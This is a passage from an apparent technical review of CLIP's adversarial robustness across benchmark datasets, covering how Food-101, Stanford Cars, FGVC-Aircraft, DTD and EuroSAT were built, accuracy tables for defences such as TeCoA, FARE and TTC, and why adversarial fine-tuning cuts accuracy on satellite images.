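Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both meanings of "robust" together by attacking the shifted images as well. They trained prompts on 16 images per ImageNet class and attacked with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. TeCoA uses a hand-written prompt here, while APT and ADAPT learn theirs.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
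|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 40.11% / 10.14% | 33.11% / 7.49% | 17.59% / 7.24% | 4.04% / 0.28% | 37.52% / 12.51% |
| APT | 41.06% / 12.02% | 33.67% / 9.09% | 18.22% / 7.87% | 4.19% / 0.36% | 37.04% / 13.29% |
| ADAPT | 41.34% / 12.02% | 34.24% / 8.92% | 18.56% / 8.22% | 4.21% / 0.36% | 38.65% / 13.87% |

ADAPT has the best average robust accuracy on the shifted sets, at 7.84% against 7.65% for APT and 6.88% for TeCoA. Its gains over APT are 0.35 points on Sketch and 0.58 on ImageNet-R, which Chen and colleagues generously describe as substantial, and APT is slightly ahead on ImageNetV2. The ImageNet-A scores are too low to rank the methods. A score of 0.36% is 27 photographs out of 7,500 and TeCoA's 0.28% is 21, while guessing at random among 200 classes would get about 0.5%.

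Chen and colleagues also used ViT-B/32, so their clean scores for TeCoA can be compared with Zhou and colleagues' scores for undefended CLIP with a hand-written prompt. TeCoA has 65% of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, 60% on ImageNetV2, 57% on ImageNet-R, 43% on Sketch and 14% on ImageNet-A. Training against attacks on ImageNet photographs thus reduced accuracy least on ImageNet itself and far more on drawings and difficult photographs. Testing this defence only on ImageNet would badly underestimate the loss of accuracy.

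Drawings hold up comparatively well under attack. TeCoA keeps 41% of its clean accuracy on Sketch, compared with 25% on ImageNet. Schlarmann and colleagues' larger models show the same tendency, but more weakly. This may be because black lines on white paper have so much contrast that a change of four brightness levels barely affects them, but neither group tested this.

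## What do Food-101, Stanford Cars and FGVC-Aircraft measure?

Papers usually treat Food-101, Stanford Cars and FGVC-Aircraft as examples of fine-grained classification, but CLIP's accuracy on them differs widely. Xing and colleagues (2025) report that undefended CLIP correctly classifies 83.9% of the images in Food-101, 52.0% in Stanford Cars and 20.1% in FGVC-Aircraft. A model can only resist an attack on an image that it classifies correctly without the attack, so whatever causes these differences also limits the robustness scores.

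### How researchers built the three sets

Bossard, Guillaumin and Van Gool (2014) built Food-101 from pictures they downloaded from foodspotting.com, a site where people photographed what they were eating and entered the type of food and the place. They kept the 101 dishes that were most popular and "consistently named", from apple pie and waffles to bibimbap and escargots, and collected 1,000 pictures of each.

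Dishes have no fixed layout, unlike street scenes, which have a ground plane and a horizon. The ingredients of a mixed salad can lie in any arrangement, and two cooks may produce very different plates from one recipe. Dishes are recognisable mostly by the colour and texture of their parts. Bossard and colleagues' own classifier did best on foods such as edamame and pho, and worst on foods such as steak, pork chop and apple pie. It confused onion rings with French fries, and carrot cake with chocolate cake.

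Bossard and colleagues cleaned the 250 test images of each dish in Food-101 by hand. They left the 750 training images alone, with their garish colours and occasional wrong labels, because they thought that practical algorithms should cope with such data. The split that Zhou and colleagues published for CoOp doesn't preserve this division. It uses all 101,000 images and puts 30,300 in the test set, but Bossard and colleagues cleaned only 25,250, so at least 5,050 test images must be uncleaned. If Zhou and colleagues drew the split at random, about three-quarters of the test images are uncleaned.

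Deciding what counts as a class was the hard part of building Stanford Cars. In *3D Object Representations for Fine-Grained Categorization*, Krause, Stark and colleagues (2013) started from a car website's list of every type made since 1990. Some cars on such a list look the same from one year to the next, and others differ only in their engines. So they ran example pictures through perceptual hashing, which gives similar-looking images similar binary codes, and merged types whose codes nearly matched. They sampled 197 classes from the remaining types and collected pictures from Flickr, Google and Bing.

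Most of the crowd workers who then checked the labels were not car experts. *Collecting a Large-Scale Dataset of Fine-Grained Cars*, a companion paper by Krause, Deng and colleagues, describes the precautions. Workers had to pass a test of hard cases. While labelling, they could see examples of the target class next to examples of similar makes, models and years. Software estimated each worker's reliability from their agreement with other workers and their answers on planted pictures whose correct labels were known.

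The public release of Stanford Cars has 196 classes rather than 197, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Both versions have 16,185 images, which suggests that someone merged two classes rather than dropping one.

A typical class name gives make, model, body type and year. *Your "Flamingo" is My "Bird"* (2020) quotes "Cadillac Escalade EXT Crew Cab 2007" and "Chevrolet Avalanche Crew Cab 2012". To see what separates similar cars, Krause and colleagues trained a classifier on a side collection of ten BMW sedans and mapped the features it relied on, which were mainly at the front and back of the car. One of their methods scored 69.5% on the 197 classes but 52.8% on the ten BMWs, even though a random guess is right far more often among ten classes. The BMW set had fewer training pictures per class, which could account for some of the gap, but the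 result still shows that the number of classes is a poor guide to difficulty.

The images in FGVC-Aircraft come from aircraft spotters, hobbyists who photograph planes and record the exact model. Maji, Rahtu and colleagues (2013), in *Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft*, asked about twenty photographers on Airliners.net for permission to use their pictures, and about ten agreed, which gave 70,000 images. The researchers kept the 100 most common aircraft variants and chose 100 pictures of each that differed as much as possible in photographer, date, airline and airport.

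Each picture has a label at three levels:

| Level | Classes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 30 | Boeing |
| Family | 70 | Boeing 737 |
| Variant | 100 | 737-700 |

CLIP papers that list 100 classes for FGVC-Aircraft use the variants. Spotters make finer distinctions, and the variant 737-700 covers 87 exact models, such as the 737-7H4. Maji and colleagues merged models when they found no evidence of a visible difference, so in principle a person can tell any two variants apart by eye, though sometimes only just. Boeing's -200, -300 and -400 variants differ mostly in length, which is hard to judge from a single photograph, and Maji and colleagues suggest counting the windows. The windows are much harder to make out in CLIP's usual input, which has about 50,000 pixels, than in the original photographs, which have one to two million.

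Some FGVC-Aircraft variants are much harder to classify than others. Maji and colleagues trained a classifier that averaged 48.7% over all variants, but it got 94.1% of the Eurofighter Typhoons right and 6.1% of the 737-300s. Its average over the eight 737 variants was 26.6%. The overall score rose to 58.5% when an answer only had to name the right family, and to 71.3% when it only had to name the right manufacturer.

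### Dish names and aircraft codes

The classifiers of 2013 and 2014 learned each class from labelled pictures and did not use the class names, whereas zero-shot CLIP is given only the names. With CoOp's prompts, it compares a picture with "a photo of apple pie, a type of food" in Food-101 and with "a photo of a 737-300, a type of aircraft" in FGVC-Aircraft.

CLIP's training data came from the internet, where people who post a picture of apple pie tend to call it apple pie. Bossard and colleagues made this more likely by choosing dishes that web users named consistently. Most people who post a picture of a 737-300 probably don't mention the variant. The variant names are also nearly identical as text, so the text encoder must have learned that one digit stands for a longer fuselage to tell a 737-300 from a 737-400. Car names are somewhere in between, since "Cadillac" and "Crew Cab" refer to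 things you can see in a picture, while "2007" mostly doesn't.

Comparing CLIP with the best single classifier in each original paper helps to separate hard pictures from unhelpful names:

| Dataset | Classifier trained on the dataset, 2013–14 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 56.4% | 83.9% | +27.5 |
| Stanford Cars | 69.5% | 52.0% | −17.5 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 48.7% | 20.1% | −28.6 |

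For classifiers much older than CLIP, Stanford Cars was the easiest of the three datasets, followed by Food-101. CLIP scores much higher than they did on Food-101 but lower on Stanford Cars and FGVC-Aircraft. The test conditions differed (Krause and colleagues cropped each picture to the car, for instance), but not in a way that would obviously produce this pattern. The difficulty of the pictures therefore can't fully explain CLIP's results.

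Zhou and colleagues' experiments with CoOp give more direct evidence that the class names limit CLIP's accuracy. They compared CoOp with a linear probe, which keeps CLIP's image vectors but replaces the text vectors with ones trained on labelled images, and so never uses the class names. The two methods did about equally well on Aircraft. With 16 labelled images per class, CoOp beat the hand-written prompt by more than ten points on both Aircraft and Cars. CLIP's image vectors must therefore contain information about the variants that the names alone don't pick out.

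They also tried training a separate prompt for each class instead of one for the whole dataset. Separate prompts worked better on Cars and Aircraft, while a shared prompt worked better on Food-101. This may be because each model code, unlike the name of a dish, needs its own explanation.

#### CoOp's poor result on Food-101

Training helped CoOp least on Food-101 and Oxford Pets. Zhou and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the gains tailed off as they added more labelled images. In a footnote about Food-101, they also blame its noisy training data, citing Bossard and colleagues' warning about colours and wrong labels, and conclude that CoOp is sensitive to label noise.

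Noise is a plausible cause of CoOp's weak result on Food-101. With 16 training images per dish, one wrong label affects 6% of the examples for that dish. But Zhou and colleagues didn't repeat the training on cleaned images, and noise in Food-101 can't explain the weak result on Oxford Pets. CLIP also classifies both datasets well from the class names alone, which leaves less room for improvement. This could explain a small gain but not a loss, and the footnote describes the Food-101 results as negative for both the linear probe and CoOp. Noise or overfitting therefore probably contributed.

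### Are similar classes easier to attack?

The geometry of CLIP's vectors only partly supports the idea that a small change to a picture should be enough to turn one aircraft variant into another. The idea seems obvious for variants that look almost the same, such as the 737-300 and 737-400, which differ by only a few windows.

Let f be the image vector and wᵢ and wⱼ the text vectors of two classes, all scaled to length 1 so that cosine similarity equals the inner product. CLIP scores class i higher than class j when ⟨f, wᵢ⟩ > ⟨f, wⱼ⟩, or equivalently when ⟨f, wᵢ − wⱼ⟩ > 0. The boundary between the classes is the set of vectors for which ⟨f, wᵢ − wⱼ⟩ = 0, which is a flat surface through the origin at right angles to wᵢ − wⱼ.

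The shortest way from f to the boundary runs straight against that direction. Let n = (wᵢ − wⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, which has length 1, and move f by a distance d:

⟨f − d·n, wᵢ − wⱼ⟩ = ⟨f, wᵢ − wⱼ⟩ − d·‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

Setting this to zero gives

d = ⟨f, wᵢ − wⱼ⟩ / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

*DeepFool* (2015) bases an attack on this distance. With many classes, the attacker computes d for every wrong class and moves the image toward the nearest boundary. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that DeepFool handles a deep network's curved boundaries by treating them as flat around the current image, moving the image to the closest one, and repeating until the label changes.

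The top of the fraction is the lead of the right class over the wrong one. The bottom measures how different the two text vectors are, and equals √(2 − 2cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)). Here are three cases with invented numbers:

| Pair of classes | Cosine between text vectors | ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ | Lead of the right class | Distance d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pair, small lead | 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Distant pair | 0.68 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
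| Close pair, larger lead | 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The first two rows fit the intuition, because the image in the close pair is half as far from the boundary as the image in the distant pair. In the third row, the text vectors are as similar as those of the close pair, but the image is farther from the boundary than in the distant pair, even though its lead is less than half as large. Making two names more alike usually shrinks the lead, but it also shrinks the number we divide the lead by to get the distance.

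Since f has length 1, d is also the cosine of the angle between f and wᵢ − wⱼ, so it measures how far f points in the direction that distinguishes the two names. Two names can be almost the same and still not be confused if the image encoder registers the feature in which they differ, which it apparently doesn't for the 737s.

If every image vector coincided with the text vector of its class, the distance from an image vector to the boundary between two classes would depend only on how similar their text vectors are. It would be √((1 − c)/2), where c is the cosine between the two text vectors. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, trained a small image network towards roughly this situation, using attacked images and, as fixed targets, CLIP's text vectors for the 100 class names of CIFAR-100. The network learned slowly, and after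 200 passes through the data its accuracy was far below that of a network with widely spaced targets.

The text vectors were crowded together, with an average cosine of 0.78 for one version of CLIP. Li and colleagues spread them out until the average was 0.20, keeping neighbours next to each other. Robust accuracy then came close to that of the network with widely spaced targets. With these averages, the formula gives a distance from a text vector to the boundary of 0.33 before the change and 0.63 after it.

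Ordinary CLIP isn't in that situation. Also, d is a distance between vectors, but the attacker changes pixels. How far a change of one brightness level can move f depends on the image encoder, which may be much easier to push in some directions than in others. Two pictures at the same distance from a boundary can need very different attacks.

Rewording the prompts also moves the decision boundary. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) found that attacks aimed at one fixed template often failed when the evaluation used richer descriptions of the classes. Robust accuracy on Stanford Cars or FGVC-Aircraft therefore depends partly on which prompts the attacker targeted.

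#### Experiments on class similarity

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2019) ran the most direct test in *Measuring Dataset Granularity*. They built three groups of 50 species from CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, choosing similar species for the first, dissimilar species for the second and random species for the third. They fine-tuned the same kind of network on each group and used DeepFool to estimate the smallest change to each image that would flip its predicted label, relative to the size of the image. In a second test, they stopped DeepFool after five steps and counted the images that the network still classified correctly.

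| Group of 50 species | Average change needed | Accuracy after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0.95% | 1.07% |
| Random | 1.59% | 3.74% |
| Dissimilar | 2.16% | 6.94% |

The similar species needed a change less than half as large as the dissimilar ones did. The number of classes and the type of network were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that similarity matters. Part of the gap may still be ordinary error, because networks make more mistakes on similar species even without an attack, and a picture the network already gets wrong needs no change. Cui and colleagues don't separate the two effects.

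Adversarially trained networks show a similar pattern. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that attacks on CIFAR-10 often made networks confuse cats and dogs but seldom made them mistake an animal for a vehicle. In *DAFA* (2024), classes closer to the others tended to have lower accuracy. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) found that moving classes closer together can significantly reduce robust accuracy while leaving clean accuracy about the same.

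Researchers disagree about whether variation within a class also affects robustness. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) tentatively links robustness to the distance between classes divided by the distance within them. If that were right, a varied class such as steak would be fragile even without a close neighbour. But *DAFA* found no relation between accuracy and the variance within a class.

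Two other studies complicate the picture:

- *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (2019) found that an ordinary classifier lost more accuracy under attack on CUB's birds than on a coarser set of animals. For a classifier that worked from lists of attributes, however, the attributes had to change more on the birds before it made a mistake. The paper's explanation is that similar species share many attributes, so changing one or two isn't enough.
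- *Feature Averaging* (2024) trained networks on the same pictures with either ten labels or two, then scored both on the two-label task. The networks trained with ten labels were more robust. Learning fine distinctions can therefore help, at least when the test requires only coarse ones.

On balance, the evidence supports the claim as a tendency, but most of it comes from experiments on images of birds and on small photographs. None of these experiments attacked CLIP on images of dishes, cars or aircraft.

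### The floor on Aircraft

Cui and colleagues also measured how fine-grained seven datasets are, including these three. Aircraft was the most fine-grained with every network they tried. If similarity between classes were the main influence on robustness, CLIP's correct answers on Aircraft should be the easiest to overturn.

Xing and colleagues' results allow a rough check. Each cell gives clean accuracy, robust accuracy at 1/255, and robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy. TTC is the only test-time defence among the four.

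| Model | Food-101 | Stanford Cars | FGVC-Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 83.88% / 0.70% (1%) | 52.02% / 0.02% (0%) | 20.10% / 0.00% (0%) |
| TeCoA | 29.98% / 13.90% (46%) | 20.91% / 8.76% (42%) | 5.31% / 2.49% (47%) |
| PMG-AFT | 36.61% / 18.57% (51%) | 25.44% / 11.65% (46%) | 5.55% / 2.22% (40%) |
| FARE | 55.31% / 11.65% (21%) | 38.68% / 6.75% (17%) | 10.86% / 1.35% (12%) |
| TTC | 82.18% / 57.84% (70%) | 48.16% / 33.01% (69%) | 18.00% / 13.77% (77%) |

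PMG-AFT and FARE keep the smallest share of their accuracy on Aircraft, which fits the claim, but TeCoA and TTC keep the largest share there. This may be a selection effect, because the few aircraft that these models recognise are probably the distinctive ones. The Spitfire, for example, does not closely resemble any other aircraft in the list.

Results on other datasets only loosely support the claim. TeCoA keeps 54% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet, 77% on the common objects of Caltech101 and 80% on the ten broad classes of STL-10. These percentages are all higher than on Food-101, Stanford Cars or FGVC-Aircraft. But TeCoA also keeps 62% on Oxford Pets and 60% on Flowers102, which are fine-grained too.

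Low robust accuracy on Aircraft is therefore mostly due to low clean accuracy. TeCoA recognises 5.3% of the aircraft before any attack and chance accuracy is 1%, so any useful result has to fall within a range of about four points. Under attack, TeCoA classifies 83 of the 3,333 test images correctly, PMG-AFT 74 and FARE 45. FARE does worse than the other two, but TeCoA leads PMG-AFT by only nine images and the 95% margin of error on each score is about half a point, or 17 images, so these results don't show which of those two is better.

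On Food-101, PMG-AFT beats TeCoA by 4.7 points, which is far too much to be chance. When accuracy is averaged over 16 datasets, that gap changes the difference between the two methods by 0.29 points, and the gap on FGVC-Aircraft changes it by 0.02.

Two test-time defences rise above this floor on Aircraft. TTC reaches 13.8%, and a defence that combines predictions from flipped and cropped copies of the picture reaches 6.2%. Both leave CLIP's encoder unchanged and so keep most of its clean accuracy, whereas the three retrained encoders lost between half and three-quarters of it. The attacker in these tests didn't know about the test-time defences, which makes the defences look stronger. Even a defence that preserved all of CLIP's answers would reach only 20%.

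Food-101 leaves much more room for defences to differ. Undefended CLIP's accuracy falls almost to zero under attack, while the defences that Xing and colleagues tested reach between 8.0% and 57.8%, excluding plain random noise, which hardly helps. Because CLIP can match the dishes to their names, a low score is usually due to the defence.

TeCoA's robust accuracy of 13.9% on Food-101 reflects accuracy lost in training as well as accuracy lost to the attack. It is 70 points below CLIP's clean accuracy, and the model lost 54 of those points during training, before any image was attacked. This TeCoA model was trained on TinyImageNet and lost much of CLIP's ability to recognize food.

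Accuracy over FGVC-Aircraft's 100 variants counts mistaking a 737-300 for a 737-400 the same as mistaking it for a Spitfire. Scoring by family or manufacturer would probably be more informative, and Maji and colleagues' labels already allow this. *Adaptive Verifiable Training Using Pairwise Class Similarity* (2020) argues that in safety-critical uses, confusing similar classes is likely to be less harmful than confusing dissimilar ones, so it proposes a smaller perturbation budget between similar classes and a larger one between dissimilar ones.

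## What do the texture set DTD and the satellite set EuroSAT add?

ImageNet and the three fine-grained datasets test whether a classifier can identify the object in a photograph. DTD instead requires it to recognize a surface's texture, whatever object the surface belongs to. EuroSAT requires it to identify the kind of land in a satellite image, taken from above rather than from the ordinary viewpoint of a person holding a camera.

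Both datasets are hard for undefended CLIP, which reaches about 41% clean accuracy on DTD and 43% on EuroSAT, even though EuroSAT has only ten classes. Training CLIP to resist attacks lowers clean accuracy moderately on DTD's textures but most of the way to chance on EuroSAT's satellite images.

### How DTD's pictures got their adjectives

In *Describing Textures in the Wild*, Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2013) started with 98 English words that an earlier psychological study had identified as describing textures. They dropped words about the shape of a surface, such as "corrugated", and words that don't necessarily describe anything visible, such as "messy". They also merged words with similar meanings, so that "coiled", "spiraled" and "corkscrewed" became one class. That left 47 adjectives, including "banded", "cobwebbed", "knitted" and "veined".

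The researchers searched Google and Flickr for each adjective and related terms, and downloaded about 100,000 images. Crowd workers removed pictures that were watermarked, poor in quality, or not almost completely filled by a texture. Three workers then voted on whether each remaining picture matched its adjective. The researchers checked about 200 of the highest-rated pictures for each adjective by hand and kept 120, for a total of 5,640.

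In DTD images the texture fills the frame, so a photo may show the weave of a basket but not the whole basket. This probably puts CLIP at a disadvantage, because it was trained on captions from the web, and someone who posts a picture of a scarf is more likely to write "scarf" than "knitted".

However, some DTD pictures still show recognisable objects, and a model can get "potholed" right by recognising a road. *Describing Textures using Natural Language* (2020) collected free-text descriptions of each DTD picture from five people, then left out the classes "freckled" and "potholed" because they mostly show human faces and road scenes and people used few texture words to describe them.

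### One label for pictures with several textures

Cimpoi and colleagues point out that a piece of marble can be veined, stratified and cracked at the same time. A follow-up paper, *Deep filter banks for texture recognition, description, and segmentation* (2015), calls these adjectives subjective because they depend on human judgement as well as on the object, whereas an object's material is an objective fact.

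The researchers therefore collected extra labels. Asking about all 46 other adjectives for every picture would have cost too much, so they did this for only 12 pictures per class and used the answers to estimate how often each pair of adjectives occurs together. For the remaining pictures, they asked only about adjectives that were reasonably likely to apply. Five people answered each question, and a statistical model combined their answers, giving less weight to unreliable workers. With about ten questions per picture, the procedure found every applicable adjective for at least 75% of the pictures. For another 20%, it missed one in four applicable adjectives on average.

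CLIP papers seem to ignore these extra labels. The split that Zhou and colleagues published for CoOp has 36 DTD test images per class, exactly 30% of the 120 pictures collected for each adjective. Each picture's label is therefore evidently the adjective it was collected under. Crowd workers had voted on whether a picture matched that adjective, not on which of the 47 adjectives described it best.

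Suppose the search for "veined" found a picture of marble that is also cracked. If CLIP answers "cracked", the answer is true but counts as an error. CLIP's clean accuracy of 40.64% therefore understates how often it picks an adjective that fits. Robust accuracy has the same problem, because an attack that changes the answer from "veined" to "cracked" counts as a success though both are true. Such cases are probably common, because the list includes "banded", "lined" and "striped", as well as "dotted" and "polka-dotted". Researchers could avoid this by using the extra labels to accept any adjective that the annotators accepted.

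Classifiers hold up relatively well against attacks on DTD's pictures of textures. At an attack budget of 1/255, undefended CLIP keeps 7% of its clean accuracy on DTD, compared with 2% on ImageNet and 1% or less on the other four datasets. In 2025 tests by Xing and colleagues, TeCoA keeps 70% of its clean accuracy on DTD, compared with 46% on Food-101 and 42% on Stanford Cars. This may be because a texture repeats across the whole picture, so an attacker has to disguise many copies of the same pattern, but these tests can't confirm that.

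### EuroSAT's patches of land

*EuroSAT* (Helber, Bischke and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2019) used images from Sentinel-2A, a European Space Agency satellite. The dataset contains 27,000 patches of 64 by 64 pixels, cut from images of areas around cities in 34 European countries. Each pixel covers a 10-metre square of ground, so a patch is 640 metres wide. A detached house takes up about one pixel, and a car is too small to see.

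Every patch has one of ten labels:

- **Farmland:** annual crop, permanent crop (such as orchards and vineyards) and pasture
- **Built-up land:** highway, residential buildings and industrial buildings
- **Water:** river, and sea or lake
- **Undeveloped land:** forest and herbaceous vegetation

EuroSAT has 2,000 to 3,000 patches per class. A classifier that always predicted one of the largest classes would score 11.1%, slightly more than the 10% it would score if all ten classes were the same size.

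The satellite records 13 spectral bands, from violet-blue light at 443 nanometres to short-wave infrared at 2,190. Four bands have the full resolution of 10 metres per pixel, six have 20 metres and three have 60. The three coarsest are used mainly to correct for the atmosphere. Papers that test CLIP use a colour version of EuroSAT made from only the red, green and blue bands, because CLIP takes ordinary colour pictures.

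The three colour bands are enough to tell EuroSAT's classes apart without the other ten. When Helber and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on 80% of the colour patches, it classified 98.57% of the rest correctly. It did slightly worse on two other combinations of three bands, both of which included infrared, but this comparison favours the colour version because the network had first learned from ordinary photographs. The errors included confusing types of farmland with one another and highways with rivers, which can both look like a thin line across a patch.

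EuroSAT's pictures therefore contain enough information to tell the classes apart. CLIP's difficulty is in matching a view from directly overhead, with no horizon and no right way up, to a name such as "herbaceous vegetation".

### How an attack reaches a EuroSAT image

An RGB image in EuroSAT contains 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 brightness values. CLIP's usual input is 224 by 224 pixels, so preprocessing enlarges the image 3.5 times in each direction by interpolating between the original pixels. The result has 150,528 values, 12.25 times as many, but no more information about the ground. Each new pixel covers an area about 2.9 metres across, although the satellite could not distinguish anything much smaller than 10 metres.

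Xing and colleagues apply CLIP's preprocessing to all their datasets, and their formula adds the attack to the image the encoder receives. The attack therefore most likely changes the enlarged image rather than the original. With a budget of 1/255, PGD can raise one enlarged pixel by one brightness level and lower the next by one, even though both came from the same original pixel.

Someone who tampered with the original file could not make such a fine pattern. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 100 and 110, and the enlargement puts 103 and 107 between them. The attacker can change the 100 to 101 and the 110 to 109, but the values in between are still calculated from those two pixels. With linear interpolation, every enlarged value is a weighted average of original ones, so changing each pixel in the file by at most one level changes each pixel in the enlargement by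 at most one level. An attacker who works on the enlarged picture can therefore reproduce any attack on the file, but most attacks on the enlarged picture have no equivalent in the file. CLIP uses bicubic interpolation, which can overshoot a little, so this holds only approximately.

The usual test therefore gives the attacker more freedom than access to the EuroSAT file would, so it probably understates how well a model would resist tampering with the file. The difference mostly disappears for large photographs, such as those in FGVC-Aircraft, because CLIP shrinks them. Someone with access to the original can usually produce a desired change in one input pixel by changing the block of pixels it is computed from.

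Tampering with the satellite's measurements would differ from changing the final picture, because the sensor records brightness in finer steps than the 256 levels of an ordinary colour file, and software converts its readings before CLIP receives them. A change of one level in the picture therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed change in the measurements. CLIP uses only three of the 13 bands, so changes to the other ten would not affect it, though they could cause errors in a system that uses them all.

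### Clean accuracy collapses after adversarial fine-tuning

Schlarmann and colleagues trained TeCoA and FARE on attacked ImageNet pictures at two budgets each and measured these clean accuracies:

| Model | EuroSAT | DTD | Average over 13 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 62.6% | 55.2% | 73.1% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 26.1% | 44.4% | 60.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 25.4% | 50.0% | 67.0% |
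| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 22.5% | 38.0% | 54.2% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 18.3% | 43.8% | 61.1% |

The models keep between 29% and 42% of CLIP's accuracy on EuroSAT, compared with 69% to 91% on DTD. FARE's result is more surprising than TeCoA's because FARE is designed to keep image vectors close to those of the original CLIP. At the smaller budget, FARE has higher clean accuracy than TeCoA on all of the 13 datasets except EuroSAT.

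Later papers reported the same collapse with a smaller version of CLIP. The next table combines results from Xing and colleagues with Liu and colleagues' 2026 results for CLBP and an earlier form of adversarial prompt tuning called FAP.

| Model | What training changes | EuroSAT, clean | EuroSAT, attacked at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | nothing | 42.59% | 0.03% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on unattacked pictures | image encoder | 27.64% | 0.04% |
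| TeCoA | image encoder | 16.58% | 11.96% |
| PMG-AFT | image encoder | 18.53% | 12.60% |
| FARE | image encoder | 21.88% | 10.67% |
| FAP | prompts | 18.80% | 10.79% |
| CLBP | prompts and small added networks | 26.86% | 18.96% |
| Random noise | nothing | 53.24% | 0.15% |
| TTC | nothing | 53.24% | 12.19% |

TeCoA keeps 72% of its clean accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy is low. Its robust accuracy is less than a percentage point above the 11.1% a model would score by always guessing one of the largest classes. TTC has nearly the same robust accuracy but three times the clean accuracy. A robust accuracy of 12% can therefore come from a model that recognises land types but loses most of its accuracy under attack, or from one that barely recognises them even without an attack.

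CLBP is the most robust model in this table, but its clean accuracy is nearly 16 points below undefended CLIP's. Its average over ten datasets is slightly higher than CLIP's, so a reader who looked only at that average would miss this loss.

Adding random noise of up to four brightness levels to each pixel value raises CLIP's clean accuracy on EuroSAT by more than ten points, but it adds no more than 1.2 points on any of the other 15 datasets. One possible reason is that EuroSAT's enlarged patches are unnaturally smooth and noise makes them look more like ordinary photographs, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

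TTC first adds random noise to a picture and measures how far the image vector moves. The vector of an attacked picture tends to move unusually little, so if the vector moves far enough, TTC treats the picture as clean and classifies the noisy version. TTC's clean accuracy on EuroSAT is the same as that of random noise alone, which suggests that it did this for practically every clean picture. Its ten-point gain in clean accuracy therefore comes from the noise rather than from its defence against attacks.

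### Why is the loss so large on EuroSAT?

The small size of the patches is not a sufficient explanation. CIFAR-10's pictures of everyday objects and animals are only 32 by 32 pixels, so CLIP has to enlarge them twice as much as EuroSAT's. Yet the four retrained models of Schlarmann and colleagues keep 82% to 94% of CLIP's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Three other explanations fit the evidence better.

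#### Too few satellite pictures in training

Adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet trains the model on many photographs of objects and animals but hardly any of land from above. The best evidence that this matters is the version of CLIP that Xing and colleagues fine-tuned on unattacked pictures from TinyImageNet. It lost 15 points of accuracy on EuroSAT, while TeCoA, which was trained on attacked versions of the same kind of picture, lost 26. More than half of TeCoA's loss can therefore occur without adversarial training. With ordinary fine-tuning, CLIP lost 35% of its original accuracy on EuroSAT, a larger share than on any of the other 15 datasets.

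FAP and CLBP also learn only from ImageNet in this test, and their EuroSAT accuracy falls too, even though they leave CLIP's encoders frozen. Evidently, the collapse can happen without changing encoder weights.

FARE's mathematics shows why its attempt to preserve CLIP may not help here. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the similarity between a picture x and a text t can change only as much as the image vector allows:

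|cos(φ′(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ(x), ψ(t))| ≤ min(2/‖φ(x)‖, 2/‖φ′(x)‖) · ‖φ′(x) − φ(x)‖

Here φ is the original image encoder, φ′ is the retrained one, and ψ is the text encoder. If the image vector doesn't move, none of its similarities change. But FARE's training keeps the vectors in place only for ImageNet pictures, and it doesn't directly control how far the vectors of satellite pictures move.

The guarantee is also weak for classes with similar scores. Suppose the right class leads the runner-up by 0.02, as in the ramen example, and the image vector moves by a fraction r of its length. Each similarity can change by up to 2r, so the lead can shrink by up to 4r. The formula guarantees the same answer only if r is below 0.005.

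Two newer defences replace ImageNet with more varied data:

- **AdvFLYP:** Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, blame both the narrow training data and the use of class labels. They fine-tune CLIP on a million attacked pictures from the web, with the captions that came with them. That is slightly fewer pictures than ImageNet contains, so the improvement they report over earlier methods on 14 datasets isn't due to a larger training set. However, they changed the training objective along with the pictures.
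- **ΔCLIP:** Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, train a CLIP-type model on attacked web pictures from the beginning, rather than retraining a finished one. It scores 63.3% on unattacked pictures from ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, against 43.9% for FARE and 39.6% for TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. ΔCLIP is also a larger model that takes larger pictures, so the training data may not account for the whole difference.

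Both results support the idea that training only on ImageNet worsens performance on other kinds of pictures. They are less direct evidence about EuroSAT, because neither comparison isolates the effect of adding satellite images.

#### Loss of fine detail

A model that resists attacks has to ignore small changes in pixel values. This could hurt on EuroSAT, where pasture and herbaceous vegetation may differ only in faint variations of green. Xing and colleagues tested how sensitive different encoders are by adding random noise n to clean pictures and computing the relative movement of the image vector:

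τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

The vectors moved much less in the adversarially fine-tuned encoders than in the original CLIP, on average across pictures from 16 datasets. The researchers conclude that adversarial fine-tuning makes the encoder less able to detect subtle differences.

A loss of detail could explain the 11-point gap in clean accuracy between TeCoA and the model fine-tuned on unattacked pictures. It would also explain why the models that Schlarmann and colleagues trained at 4/255 did worse on EuroSAT than those trained at 2/255, although most of the drop in accuracy had already occurred at 2/255. But detail matters for textures as well, and accuracy on DTD fell far less. The textures in DTD may have stronger contrast than fields seen from space, but nobody checked this in these experiments.

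#### Awkward class names

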